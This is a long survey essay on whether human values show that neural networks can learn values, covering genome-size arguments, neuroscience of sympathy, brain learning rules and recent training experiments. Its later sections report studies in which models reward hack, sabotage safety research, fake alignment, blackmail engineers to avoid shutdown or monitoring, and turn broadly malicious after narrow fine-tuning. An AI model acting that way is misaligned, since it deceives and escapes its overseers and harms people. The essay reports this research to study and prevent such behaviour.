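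Several commenters concluded that if the innate part of the brain comes to 7.5 MB, it is about the size of an ordinary software project, which was not the conclusion Yudkowsky had intended. Engineers already specify similar things before they train a network, such as how many layers it has, which parts receive which inputs, how fast each part learns and what earns a reward. On this view, the genome corresponds to the developer's code and the adult brain to the trained network, so Yudkowsky should have compared the genome with the network's code, which is also compact, rather than with the huge network itself.

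But the size of a program does not measure how hard it is to find. There are $2^{60{,}000{,}000}$ different files of 7.5 MB, and nobody could find the right one by trying them. Engineers can write large programs because they know what each piece should do, and nobody yet knows this for the pieces that lead a child to care. The size estimate would matter to someone who hoped to copy the genome's wiring information without understanding it, but they would also need something like a cell to read it.

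The small genome may also matter because a mutation can only adjust a short recipe, so evolution had to rely on simple tricks that worked in many situations. Feeling what others feel may be one of them. A network with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has over 250,000 times as much room as 7.5 MB, so it could hold separate rules for when the developer is watching and when she is not. This is a better argument for Yudkowsky's pessimism than the estimate, but it is not decisive. Large networks often learn general rules even when they have enough room to memorise every example, so having room for a complicated rule does not mean training will produce one.

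### The same learner with a different past

Late in this part of the conversation, Alexander proposed a simple test: building a learner with the brain's size and structure and giving it the same experiences as a child. He expected it to learn "don't steal" as a child does, almost by definition. Yudkowsky said it obviously would not, and that a child's experience was not in the right format for gradient descent. Alexander decided that he himself had confused evolution's learning with the child's, and dropped the subject.

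Many of the commenters thought that he had been right the first time, for the same reason that Pope set aside the history of the species. Let $S$ be everything about the learner at the start, including its wiring, its learning rule and its reward function. Let $D$ be its experience, $H$ the history that produced $S$, and $V$ the values it ends up with. Then

$$P(V \mid S, D, H) = P(V \mid S, D)$$

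so it makes no difference whether evolution or an engineer produced the structure.

The equation is correct, but it applies to Alexander's question of what would happen if an engineer had built such a learner, not Yudkowsky's question of whether an engineer could build one. The commenters' reply supports the in-principle claim, which Yudkowsky already accepts. It supports the gradient-descent claim only if the learning rule in $S$ is gradient descent, which is uncertain, and the current-methods claim only if developers can find a suitable $S$. Until they do, the history still matters as evidence about how rare such structures are.

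Gradient descent could learn from a child's experience even though that experience does not come with correct answers. It needs an error to reduce, and a learner can get one by predicting what it will see or hear next and comparing the prediction with what happens. Language models learn from text this way. Prediction teaches a learner what the world is like but not what to want, so a developer would still have to supply something like the child's reward function.

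Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute and one of the commenters, raised the question of how long that reward function has to operate. In Alexander's story, a child learns not to steal and the lesson sticks for life. Byrnes thinks this is unusual because people keep adjusting to whatever satisfies their innate rewards in their current surroundings. In his view, this is why adults can slip back into childhood roles when they visit their families. If he is right, giving a machine a good childhood would not be enough, and whatever keeps adults decent would have to keep rewarding the machine for as long as it went on learning.

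### Concepts without an address

Alexander had also asked how a genome could produce something like concern about other people's pain. A genome can presumably determine how many connections a neuron makes or how far they reach, but these properties are very different from sympathy. Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) explains why it is hard for a genome to produce one by controlling the other.

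Suppose a developer wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn the concept of a tree during training, but she cannot know beforehand which parameters will encode it, so she cannot write a program that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it. Turner says the same problem applies to the genome. A child learns what death is and stores the idea somewhere in a cortex whose fine wiring is probably random at birth. No gene can connect a fear circuit to the neurons for "death", because those neurons are in different places in different people. Turner infers that evolution could not have hard-coded a circuit that fires when people think about their family, cheating on a partner, or someone's high status.

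Genes can, however, connect circuits to the senses, because the nerves from the eye are in the same place in everyone. Turner is willing to assume that babies have an innate detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. He therefore thinks that evolution supplied fairly simple rewards and learning rules, and that values grow out of these.

The genome might be able to locate a concept, such as that of a person, if the concept always formed at the same position relative to the areas that recognise shapes. Turner replies that these areas are organised very differently in people who are blind from birth. A circuit wired to the usual position would miss the concept, and blind people would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. A reader suggested that the genome could instead encode the equivalent of a few pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect the reward to whichever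 neuron responded most strongly to them. Ten pictures of a kilobyte each would use only about a thousandth of 7.5 MB. Turner does not rule out every such trick, but he put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks Turner has misunderstood how evolution works. Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022) points out that no genome has to scan a finished organ. Genes vary, the variants build slightly different hearts, and the genes for better hearts spread. If the need to locate a finished structure were an obstacle, evolution could not have produced hearts or retinas either. Miller also cites evidence that values, including political and religious ones, are heritable. A 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an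 average heritability of 0.49.

The comparison with hearts does not quite answer Turner's point. Every embryo grows its heart in the same place, so a gene that affects the heart has a similar effect in each generation. A mutation that connected fear to a particular group of cortical neurons would make one person fear death and the next fear something else, so selection could not preserve the mutation. In the discussion under *The heritability of human values*, Turner and Pope compared their argument to using chemistry to work out what can happen inside a cell, which narrows down how the cell works when it is already obvious that it does.

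Heritability doesn't settle the dispute either, because genes can influence values indirectly. Byrnes gave the example of a man who likes a certain chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and 5,000 other things. The man doesn't have a gene for each, but his genes affect his sense of taste and of beauty. Miller had also argued that on Turner's view heritability should fall as people grow up and gather experience, whereas it often rises. The rise didn't surprise Byrnes, who reasoned that a girl whose innate rewards make authoritarian ideas attractive will not hold them until she comes across them, and by adulthood she probably has.

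If Turner is right that the genome has no way to point at learned concepts, and people come to care about each other anyway, then a developer may not have to find the concept of a person inside her network before she can make it care about people. If he is wrong, she would need to discover how the genome does it, and the method might depend on features of the brain that her network lacks.

### Rewards for sympathy and approval

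Byrnes accepts that the genome cannot specify in advance where in the brain a concept will be, and has tried to explain how the brain works without that information. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out with random contents and builds up everything a person knows. The innate part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genome and issues rewards, for instance when a hungry person eats. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants.

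Fear of spiders shows how the parts could work together. The brainstem has a crude innate detector for small things that scuttle. When it fires, it makes the heart race and forces the person to pay attention to the spider. A small learning circuit then links the racing heart to the activity in the cortex that predicts it, which is the newly active pattern for "spider". Later that pattern can set off the reaction by itself, even if someone merely mentions a spider in the room. Without the forced attention, a man who was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared would learn to fear the singer.

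Byrnes thinks that sympathy develops in a similar way, starting with innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person. Over the years, a learning circuit in a girl's brain learns which patterns in her cortex go with her own pain or pleasure. When a detector signals that another person is present, her brain briefly stops attending to her own body. If the pattern for pain is active during that fraction of a second, it must be about the other person, so the innate part of her brain can treat it as a sign that the other person is in pain, without any other information about them.

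The innate part then turns this signal into a reward. In a simplified form,

$$r = a \cdot f \cdot p$$

where $p$ is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, from −1 to 1, $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and $a$ is how much seems to be at stake. A boy who takes his sister's biscuit and sees her cry has $p = -1$ and, on a good day, $f = 1$, so he feels bad. If he regards her as an enemy, $f = -1$ and the same tears are rewarding. Byrnes therefore derives compassion and spite from a single circuit.

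Byrnes thinks the circuit also explains why people want others to like them. It responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact with us or calls our name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about us. So we learn to want others to be pleased with us, as well as pleased in general. In 2025 he developed the two effects separately, calling them Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. *Social drives 1* traces sympathy from compassion to dehumanisation, which fits the theory because a person who stops seeing others as people also stops getting the signal. *Social drives 2* uses the wish for approval to explain why people follow and enforce norms. A reader objected that approval can keep a norm going but cannot start it. Sympathy might start a norm against hurting people, but hardly one against unfashionable clothes. A reply suggested that some social patterns begin for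 reasons unrelated to approval, and that approval then keeps them going.

This theory explains better than fear of punishment why a child might leave the biscuit alone when nobody is watching. The learning circuits can respond to an imagined person as well as to a present one, so the thought of a disappointed mother is unpleasant even when she is out. But the child may not think of her, and the thought will not stop a child who sees her as an enemy.

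Nobody has yet found the neurons that would signal another person's presence, and Byrnes says he has no particular insight into where they are. He is very confident in the division into two parts but considers the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". Animal experiments do not settle the matter. Rats will free a trapped companion, at least if they are friendly with it, but perhaps only because they find its happy squeaks rewarding. The latest version of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the theory as a sketch.

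If something like Byrnes's theory is true, a developer could in principle write the reward into an AI and could also change it, for example by fixing $f$ at 1 so that the machine never enjoys anyone's suffering. But the design assumes a machine that learns roughly as a brain does and has its own pleasures and pains, from which it can learn what those states are like. Byrnes proposes the work because someone may one day build such a machine. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an earlier part of his online series, presents its examples only as the kind of thing researchers should look for. So his theory makes the in-principle claim more concrete, but it doesn't show that present networks could use the same circuit.

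Beren Millidge gives the innate rewards a smaller role. In the 2023 essay that called human values an existence proof, he suggested that these values are mainly ideas people learn through language, only loosely tied to innate drives. In his view, people act on them by reasoning in words and by imitating behaviour that others approve of. This would be good news for developers, since present networks learn language better than anything else. But it does not easily explain Anderson's patients, who had little concern for anyone despite normal intelligence and good homes.

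### Wincing at someone else's toe

Yudkowsky also offered an explanation of empathy in the 2022 conversation, and returned to it with Soares in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. When someone drops a rock on their toe, people who see it tend to wince. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors needed to predict each other, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as models, since other brains worked much the same way. An ancestor could imagine being in somebody else's place and notice how their own brain responded. They suggest that sympathy began because the brain did not completely separate imagined feelings from real ones, so imagining another person's pain hurt a little.

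An AI that learns to predict people can't take this shortcut, they argue. It has no toes or pain signals, and it doesn't start with a brain like ours to use as a model. It has to learn about people from the outside, as a person might learn about the weather. They compare expecting an AI to need empathy with expecting a robot arm to need blood. Blood solves a problem for biological arms that a motor solves differently.

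Yudkowsky and Soares think that even other evolved species might lack general kindness. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in groups might have helped each other strictly according to how many genes they shared. They also think that human kindness depended on accidents of culture. For example, Christians who believed that God had made everyone equal helped to end slavery, and nobody knows whether people would have ended it without a similar belief.

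This account and Byrnes's both make sympathy depend on using one's own feelings to represent another's, but they differ on how much of it was luck. In Byrnes's version, evolution shaped a special circuit because helping friends and hurting enemies was useful, and an engineer can try to copy a circuit that has a function. A leak is harder to copy on purpose, though someone who understood it could build it in too. No one has tested the two accounts against each other.

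The argument about toes also assumes that a network keeps its model of people separate from whatever produces its own behaviour. A network trained on human writing may not, because it uses the same parameters to predict what a frightened person would say and to write its own replies. Its model of people could therefore influence how it behaves, though it could pass on malice as easily as kindness. A commenter on the 2022 conversation raised a related doubt, suggesting that training might produce an honest agent more easily than a deceptive one because lies have to be kept consistent with each other. He did not think this likely enough to rely on, but he thought nobody should confidently put the chance below 10%.

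Yudkowsky and Soares still accept that people could in principle get an AI to want the right things. But they deny that a network trained for other purposes will happen to become kind the way humans did.

### How brains adjust their synapses

If brains learned by gradient descent, human beings would be an example of gradient-descent learners with human values, although ones with a great deal of innate structure. Engineers find the gradient by backpropagation, which means running the network forwards, measuring the error at the output, and passing it backwards through the same connections to work out how much each one contributed. Neurons send signals in only one direction, so a brain that used backpropagation would seem to need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that matched the first, and nobody knows what would keep them matched.

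In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap and colleagues argued that the brain could still do something similar. The cortex has many feedback connections, which might nudge each neuron towards the activity that would have given a better result. The change in the neuron's activity would then serve as an error signal that its synapses could use without any other information from elsewhere. The feedback connections would not need to match the forward ones exactly, since Lillicrap had shown earlier that artificial networks can learn even when their feedback connections have fixed, random strengths. This makes it plausible that the brain approximates gradient descent, but does not show that it does.

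More direct evidence comes from mice. In a 2023 preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni and colleagues let mice rotate a pattern on a screen with the activity of a few neurons. The experimenters chose some neurons to turn the pattern towards the target and others to turn it away. Signals in the neurons' branches carried information about errors, and their sign depended on the neuron's role. Gradient descent needs this kind of individual correction, rather than one signal sent to the whole brain about how well things are going. But in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (2025), Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama found that synapses on different branches of the same neuron followed different rules while mice learned a movement. The brain may therefore not have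 a single learning rule.

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that the brain learns in the opposite order from backpropagation. Backpropagation changes the connections first, which then produces new activity, whereas in their theory the neurons first settle into the activity that would fit the right answer, and the connections then change to preserve it. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear and hears nothing, but still smells the salmon.

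A tiny network shows the difference. Let the sight of the river have strength 1 and activate one hidden neuron through a connection $w$, which predicts the sound through $v_1$ and the smell through $v_2$:

$$\text{sound} = v_1 w \qquad\qquad \text{smell} = v_2 w$$

All three connections start at 1. The sound should now be 0 and the smell should stay at 1. One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.2, lowers both $w$ and $v_1$ to 0.8. The expected sound falls to 0.64, but the expected smell also falls, to 0.8, although it was correct. If the hidden neuron settles first, as in Song and colleagues' theory, $v_2$ rises to compensate for the drop in $w$. When the expected sound has fallen to 0.64, the expected smell is still about 0.92. Gradient descent would correct the expected smell on later river visits, but the bear might go hungry in the meantime.

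The difference between the two rules is real but limited. For any small change $\Delta$ in the parameters,

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta) \cdot \Delta$$

so every small change that reduces the error must point at least partly in the direction that gradient descent would take. In this weak sense, any brain that gradually gets better at something is doing a rough version of gradient descent. With billions of parameters, however, an enormous number of changes reduce the error on the cases that the learner has met, and they can have quite different effects on the cases that it has not.

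The learning rule could matter for values because, in the biscuit problem, two rules that correct the same mistakes equally well might still teach different lessons. Song and colleagues found that their rule often did better than backpropagation on tasks such as learning from few examples and coping with changing conditions, but they did not test anything like a value. A developer would still lack the child's reward function even if someone proved that the brain uses gradient descent. If the brain turned out not to use it, gradient descent might still be able to reach the same values by another path.

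## Experiments that try to train values into neural networks

Researchers can find out what gradient descent can do by training networks and testing them, without first settling how brains learn. In 2025 and 2026, many tried to train language models to behave better or worse and measured how far the change spread.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. During post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly with examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and a program or another model rewards some of them. Researchers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on a narrower set of examples to change its behaviour. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

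Asking a model about its values shows only what it can state. To find out whether a value guides its actions, researchers can put it in a situation unlike its training, where it has no familiar answer to copy. They can give it a reason to act against the value, such as a goal it can reach only by cheating. Or they can train it further on something else and check whether the value survives, as a person's kindness usually does when they learn a new job. A model might pass by recognising that it is in a test, so researchers learn more from a failure than from a pass.

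### Bad advice about cars

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and asked whether it was specific to code.

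They chose eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and generated 6,000 questions on each. For every question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

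The groups with correct answers show that the wrong advice caused the change, not fine-tuning itself. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed in much the same way, so the fine-tuning did more than undo safety training. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on another OpenAI model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Because rewards carry little information, as Turing noticed, Wang and colleagues concluded that a broadly bad character must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of one.

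They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into components that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million components, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening that component made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

Such characters probably come from pretraining text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar components in four other models, searched a million web documents for text that activated them, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that one can extract the relevant structure from a model before fine-tuning, which makes it a better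 candidate for a cause than structure found only afterwards.

This is a version of the biscuit problem. "Give bad advice about cars" and "be a bad character" both fit the training examples, and gradient descent tends towards the broader lesson. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule in search of a solution that fitted the examples about as well but left the model better behaved elsewhere, and did not find one. The change to the network can also be tiny. According to a review of earlier work in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a single rank-1 adapter is enough. It leaves the network's own parameters alone and adds to one table of them, $W$, the product of two lists of numbers:

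$$W \rightarrow W + u v^{\top}$$

If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, but $u$ and $v$ together contain only 10,000.

Wang and colleagues' main test consisted of 44 questions, so it mostly measured what the models wrote in reply. The study also used artificial training data. Fine-tuning on bad material written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or had started out slightly misaligned.

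Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took an otherwise ordinary course of reinforcement learning at OpenAI and added a small number of conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. Compared with a model with the same starting point and amount of computation, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks that it had not trained on. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating. The benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so the 44 improvements are not independent, but the results are direct evidence that gradient descent can produce decent behaviour outside the situations in which a developer rewarded it.

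### Permission to cheat

Developers often reward a coding model when its program passes a set of tests, but a model can also earn that reward by cheating on the tests, which is called reward hacking. This closely resembles a person getting away with a petty theft. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' values. But when the researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the models learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned.

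Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated this with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. They trained a comparison group on a version in which cheating did not work. They then placed each model in invented situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for a financial offence and gain influence.

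By the end of training, models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time and were clearly more misaligned than models that had not. Models that had permission to cheat also did so, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny note that another group, which had published similar training environments, found no measurable benefit from giving permission to the models it tested.

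Two children might each find and eat a hidden biscuit, one believing she is stealing and the other having been told by her mother that finding biscuits is tonight's game. They get the same reward for the same act, but only the first has practised being a thief. Similarly, what the models learned about how to behave elsewhere depended partly on how the prompt described the act, not on the reward alone.

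The models with permission had not learned to refuse a chance to cheat, just as the second child has not learned "don't steal". Permission only kept one kind of behaviour from spreading to others. A developer also has to foresee the cheating to permit it, whereas a parent hopes that a child will be honest in situations nobody foresaw.

A simpler experiment suggests why the prompt has this effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained without a special prompt, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model answered in English once the researchers removed the instruction, though it still often used capitals.

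They think that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model. Suppose the model gives a training answer the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ depends on its parameters. If the error is $L = -\ln p$, then

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -(1-p)$$

Training on an answer that the model gives a probability of 1% produces a push of 0.99 towards making that answer more likely. If the prompt has already raised the probability to 99%, the push is only 0.01. By the same reasoning, a prompt that describes the model as malicious leaves less pressure to make it malicious in general. Tan and colleagues found that such a prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment, even when the training data only expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention the unwanted trait had no such effect.

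The trait does not disappear after this treatment, however. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could still become broadly misaligned when it was later told in a prompt that it wrote insecure code.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to cheat in advance. Before training it on the coding problems, they trained it on about 56,000 generated articles and other documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to discover flaws. As they had hoped, the model said it approved of cheating, including its own, and kept to this view in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

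Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the four highest scores would all fall in the prepared group by chance only about 0.8% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, at least for this model and this set of problems.

In another test, documents that linked cheating to judging actions by their consequences did have the intended effect. The model trained on them made more such judgments once it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character. They used about 200 million tokens of documents, very little compared with pretraining, and a larger collection might work better. Still, the model passed a long series of tests of its beliefs about cheating, and those tests wrongly predicted how it would behave.

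### Stories about machines

If a model learns villainous characters from its pretraining text, a developer could change that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on more than 500 billion tokens of text. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a temptation and resisted it, for one model, or gave in, for the other.

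The researchers then described thousands of situations to each model and offered two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They had based the invented documents on one set of these questions, drawn from articles, while another set, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
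|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop on the textbook questions is the better evidence, because the model had not read thousands of documents about those situations. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a weak overall tendency either way, while adding good examples produced a strong one. Adding good examples also had a larger effect than removing bad ones, perhaps because a model that has never read about a temptation has no example of resisting it.

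Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned option only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on added stories of misbehaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Post-training may correct a fault more easily if the model has learned a clear concept of it. But Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat any of the pretraining runs, and choosing between two written options is closer to stating a value than to acting on one.

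*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) tested some of the same documents on a stronger model, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. After pretraining, in a stage called midtraining, one model read about 340 million tokens of good examples, another read as many of bad examples, and a third read neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code through reinforcement learning. They still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad examples had similar effects, and both models usually did at least as well as the one that had read neither. When the models had to carry out tasks, with opportunities to cheat or break rules secretly, their average scores did not differ significantly.

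OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the result does not show what the documents would add to full post-training. But the experiment shows that a model can give better answers about how an AI should behave without behaving better when carrying out tasks.

### Reasons as well as rules

Parents explain their rules to children partly in the hope that the children will work out what to do in cases the rules never mentioned. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried something similar at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as threatening to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down.

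The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations. Misaligned behaviour in three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced examples in which the AI took the same actions but also discussed its ethical reasons for declining, and the rate fell to about 3%.

The researchers also tried an even less direct method. They wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which had nothing to gain, gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations achieved the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of examples of an AI resisting temptation. It also led to better behaviour on a broader assessment that was unlike either kind of training, as one would hope if the model had learned something more general than how to refuse blackmail.

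The experiment does not fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving better advice. A model drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to match Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%. The rewritten advice may have helped because it explained more, or because it was more consistent and more often right.

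Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one comparison, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI got a seemingly contradictory result using different documents and different reinforcement learning. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI rewarded correct solutions to problems. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

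Some tests suggested that the good behaviour belonged to a character called Claude and not to everything the model might do. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a different name. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and when asked what "you" believed. A person's honesty may also depend on the role they are playing, though rarely on their name.

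*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to teach models to reason about whatever principles a user supplies, instead of training one fixed set into them. On principles not used in training, these models' answers won between 82.5% and 94.7% of comparisons against models that only had the principles in their prompt. Learning to apply supplied principles resembles the readiness to follow norms that children develop in middle childhood. The method is useful, but it leaves the choice of norms to someone else, and a model could become very good at applying a code without caring about anyone the code protects.

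### Treating other people like oneself

None of these experiments copies a mechanism that might make people kind. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) comes closer. It starts from the idea that a model might deceive people less if it represented them more as it represents itself. The method uses pairs of prompts that are similar except that one refers to the model and the other to someone else. The researchers run the model on both, record its internal activity each time and use gradient descent to reduce the difference

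$$D(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}})$$

They applied this to three language models, five times each, and tested for deception with an invented scenario. All the fine-tuning took about 65 minutes, so this kind of experiment is inexpensive.

The method deliberately tries to create the imperfect separation of self and other that Yudkowsky and Soares think produced sympathy, but it leaves out the reward that Byrnes thinks the brain adds. That omission could matter, because representing others in the same way as oneself is helpful only if one treats oneself well. A model also needs to distinguish itself from others. If it could not tell its own goals from a user's, $D$ would be zero, but the model would be a poor helper, so the researchers also measured general performance before and after the training. A test of deception would still not show why a model had become more honest, or whether it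 cared about the person it no longer deceived.

### A charter or a profit

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to the biscuit problem. In an invented world, a model assigns ships' crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work, or choose the cheapest option. One group of models trained on text about clerks who followed the charter, another on text about clerks who maximised profit, and a control group on unrelated text. All three groups then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

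The examples could not show which motive was right, so the model's choice depended on what it had read. In cases where the motives conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit. A developer can therefore influence a model's inductive bias with text alone.

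The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the right answer was to choose profit over the charter. The model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. In the opposite case, the same number of charter examples reduced the rate of choosing profit from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the model that had mostly stopped following the charter could still recall its clauses and endorsed it about as readily as before.

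Gradient descent worked as intended here, because a model that always followed the charter would get at most 98% of the new examples right, while one that always chose profit could get all of them right. Only 164 examples distinguished the two motives, so the other 8,028 did not dilute their effect. Those 164 correspond to the occasional unnoticed theft in the biscuit problem. But many people stay honest even when they see dishonesty rewarded one time in fifty, and a developer would want a model's values to be at least that firm.

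The 2% change also made the model follow the charter less as the fair choice became more expensive. With examples that fitted both motives, it had kept to the charter even as the price rose. In a different model, Gemma-4-26B, reading the charter raised the rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model then learned from examples, but by only 8 when it then learned through reinforcement learning without reasoning first. Versions that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheaper crew.

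Rules the model had only read about influenced it less than rules it had also practised. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about them. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two clauses without worked examples. Baines and colleagues tested most conditions only once, and companies may have better methods than the published ones. A charter about ships' crews is also very different from love or compassion, but a developer who cannot make a simple rule last has reason to worry about a more complicated one.

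Bad dispositions can be just as easy to displace. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Some good dispositions hold up better than the charter did. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model resisted prompts designed to elicit bad health advice better than the model that had received equal computation. It also kept more of its good behaviour on other subjects after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but that comparison was with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning in general may have made it more resistant, whatever the rewards were for.

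These experiments support the gradient-descent claim as it applies to conduct, since networks can learn to behave decently in situations they weren't trained on. They support the current-methods claim less strongly, because present methods produce some of that conduct but leave it unclear whether it comes from a value or from a character the model is playing. The problem for the budget claim is that developers keep training their models to do more things, with rewards that are sometimes wrong. If Byrnes is right that innate rewards keep adults decent throughout their lives, a network may need some equivalent for as long as it keeps learning, or its developers will have to check its later training for the few examples that teach it something other than decency.

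## What deployed language models show

Gradient descent produced every language model now in use. If even one of these models holds human values, it is a second existence proof, the gradient-descent claim and the current-methods claim are both true, and nobody needs to argue for them from children or brains. But people disagree about whether any language model cares about others, whereas the argument from human beings can start from the fact that most people do, which hardly anyone disputes.

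People who study models in ordinary use can't change one thing and see what follows, as researchers who fine-tune a model can. When a chatbot gives a user an honest but unwelcome answer, the honesty could come from its pretraining text, from its post-training, from standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation, or from the way the user asked. But observers do learn what real people ask for, and they see a great many cases. If a model does something terrible in one conversation out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching it, while 700,000 conversations would contain about seven examples.

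### Three hundred thousand conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 on Anthropic's chat service. They kept the 308,210 in which a good answer depended more on judgment than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the conversations and list the values shown in each one, using short labels. The same model had taken part in most of the conversations.

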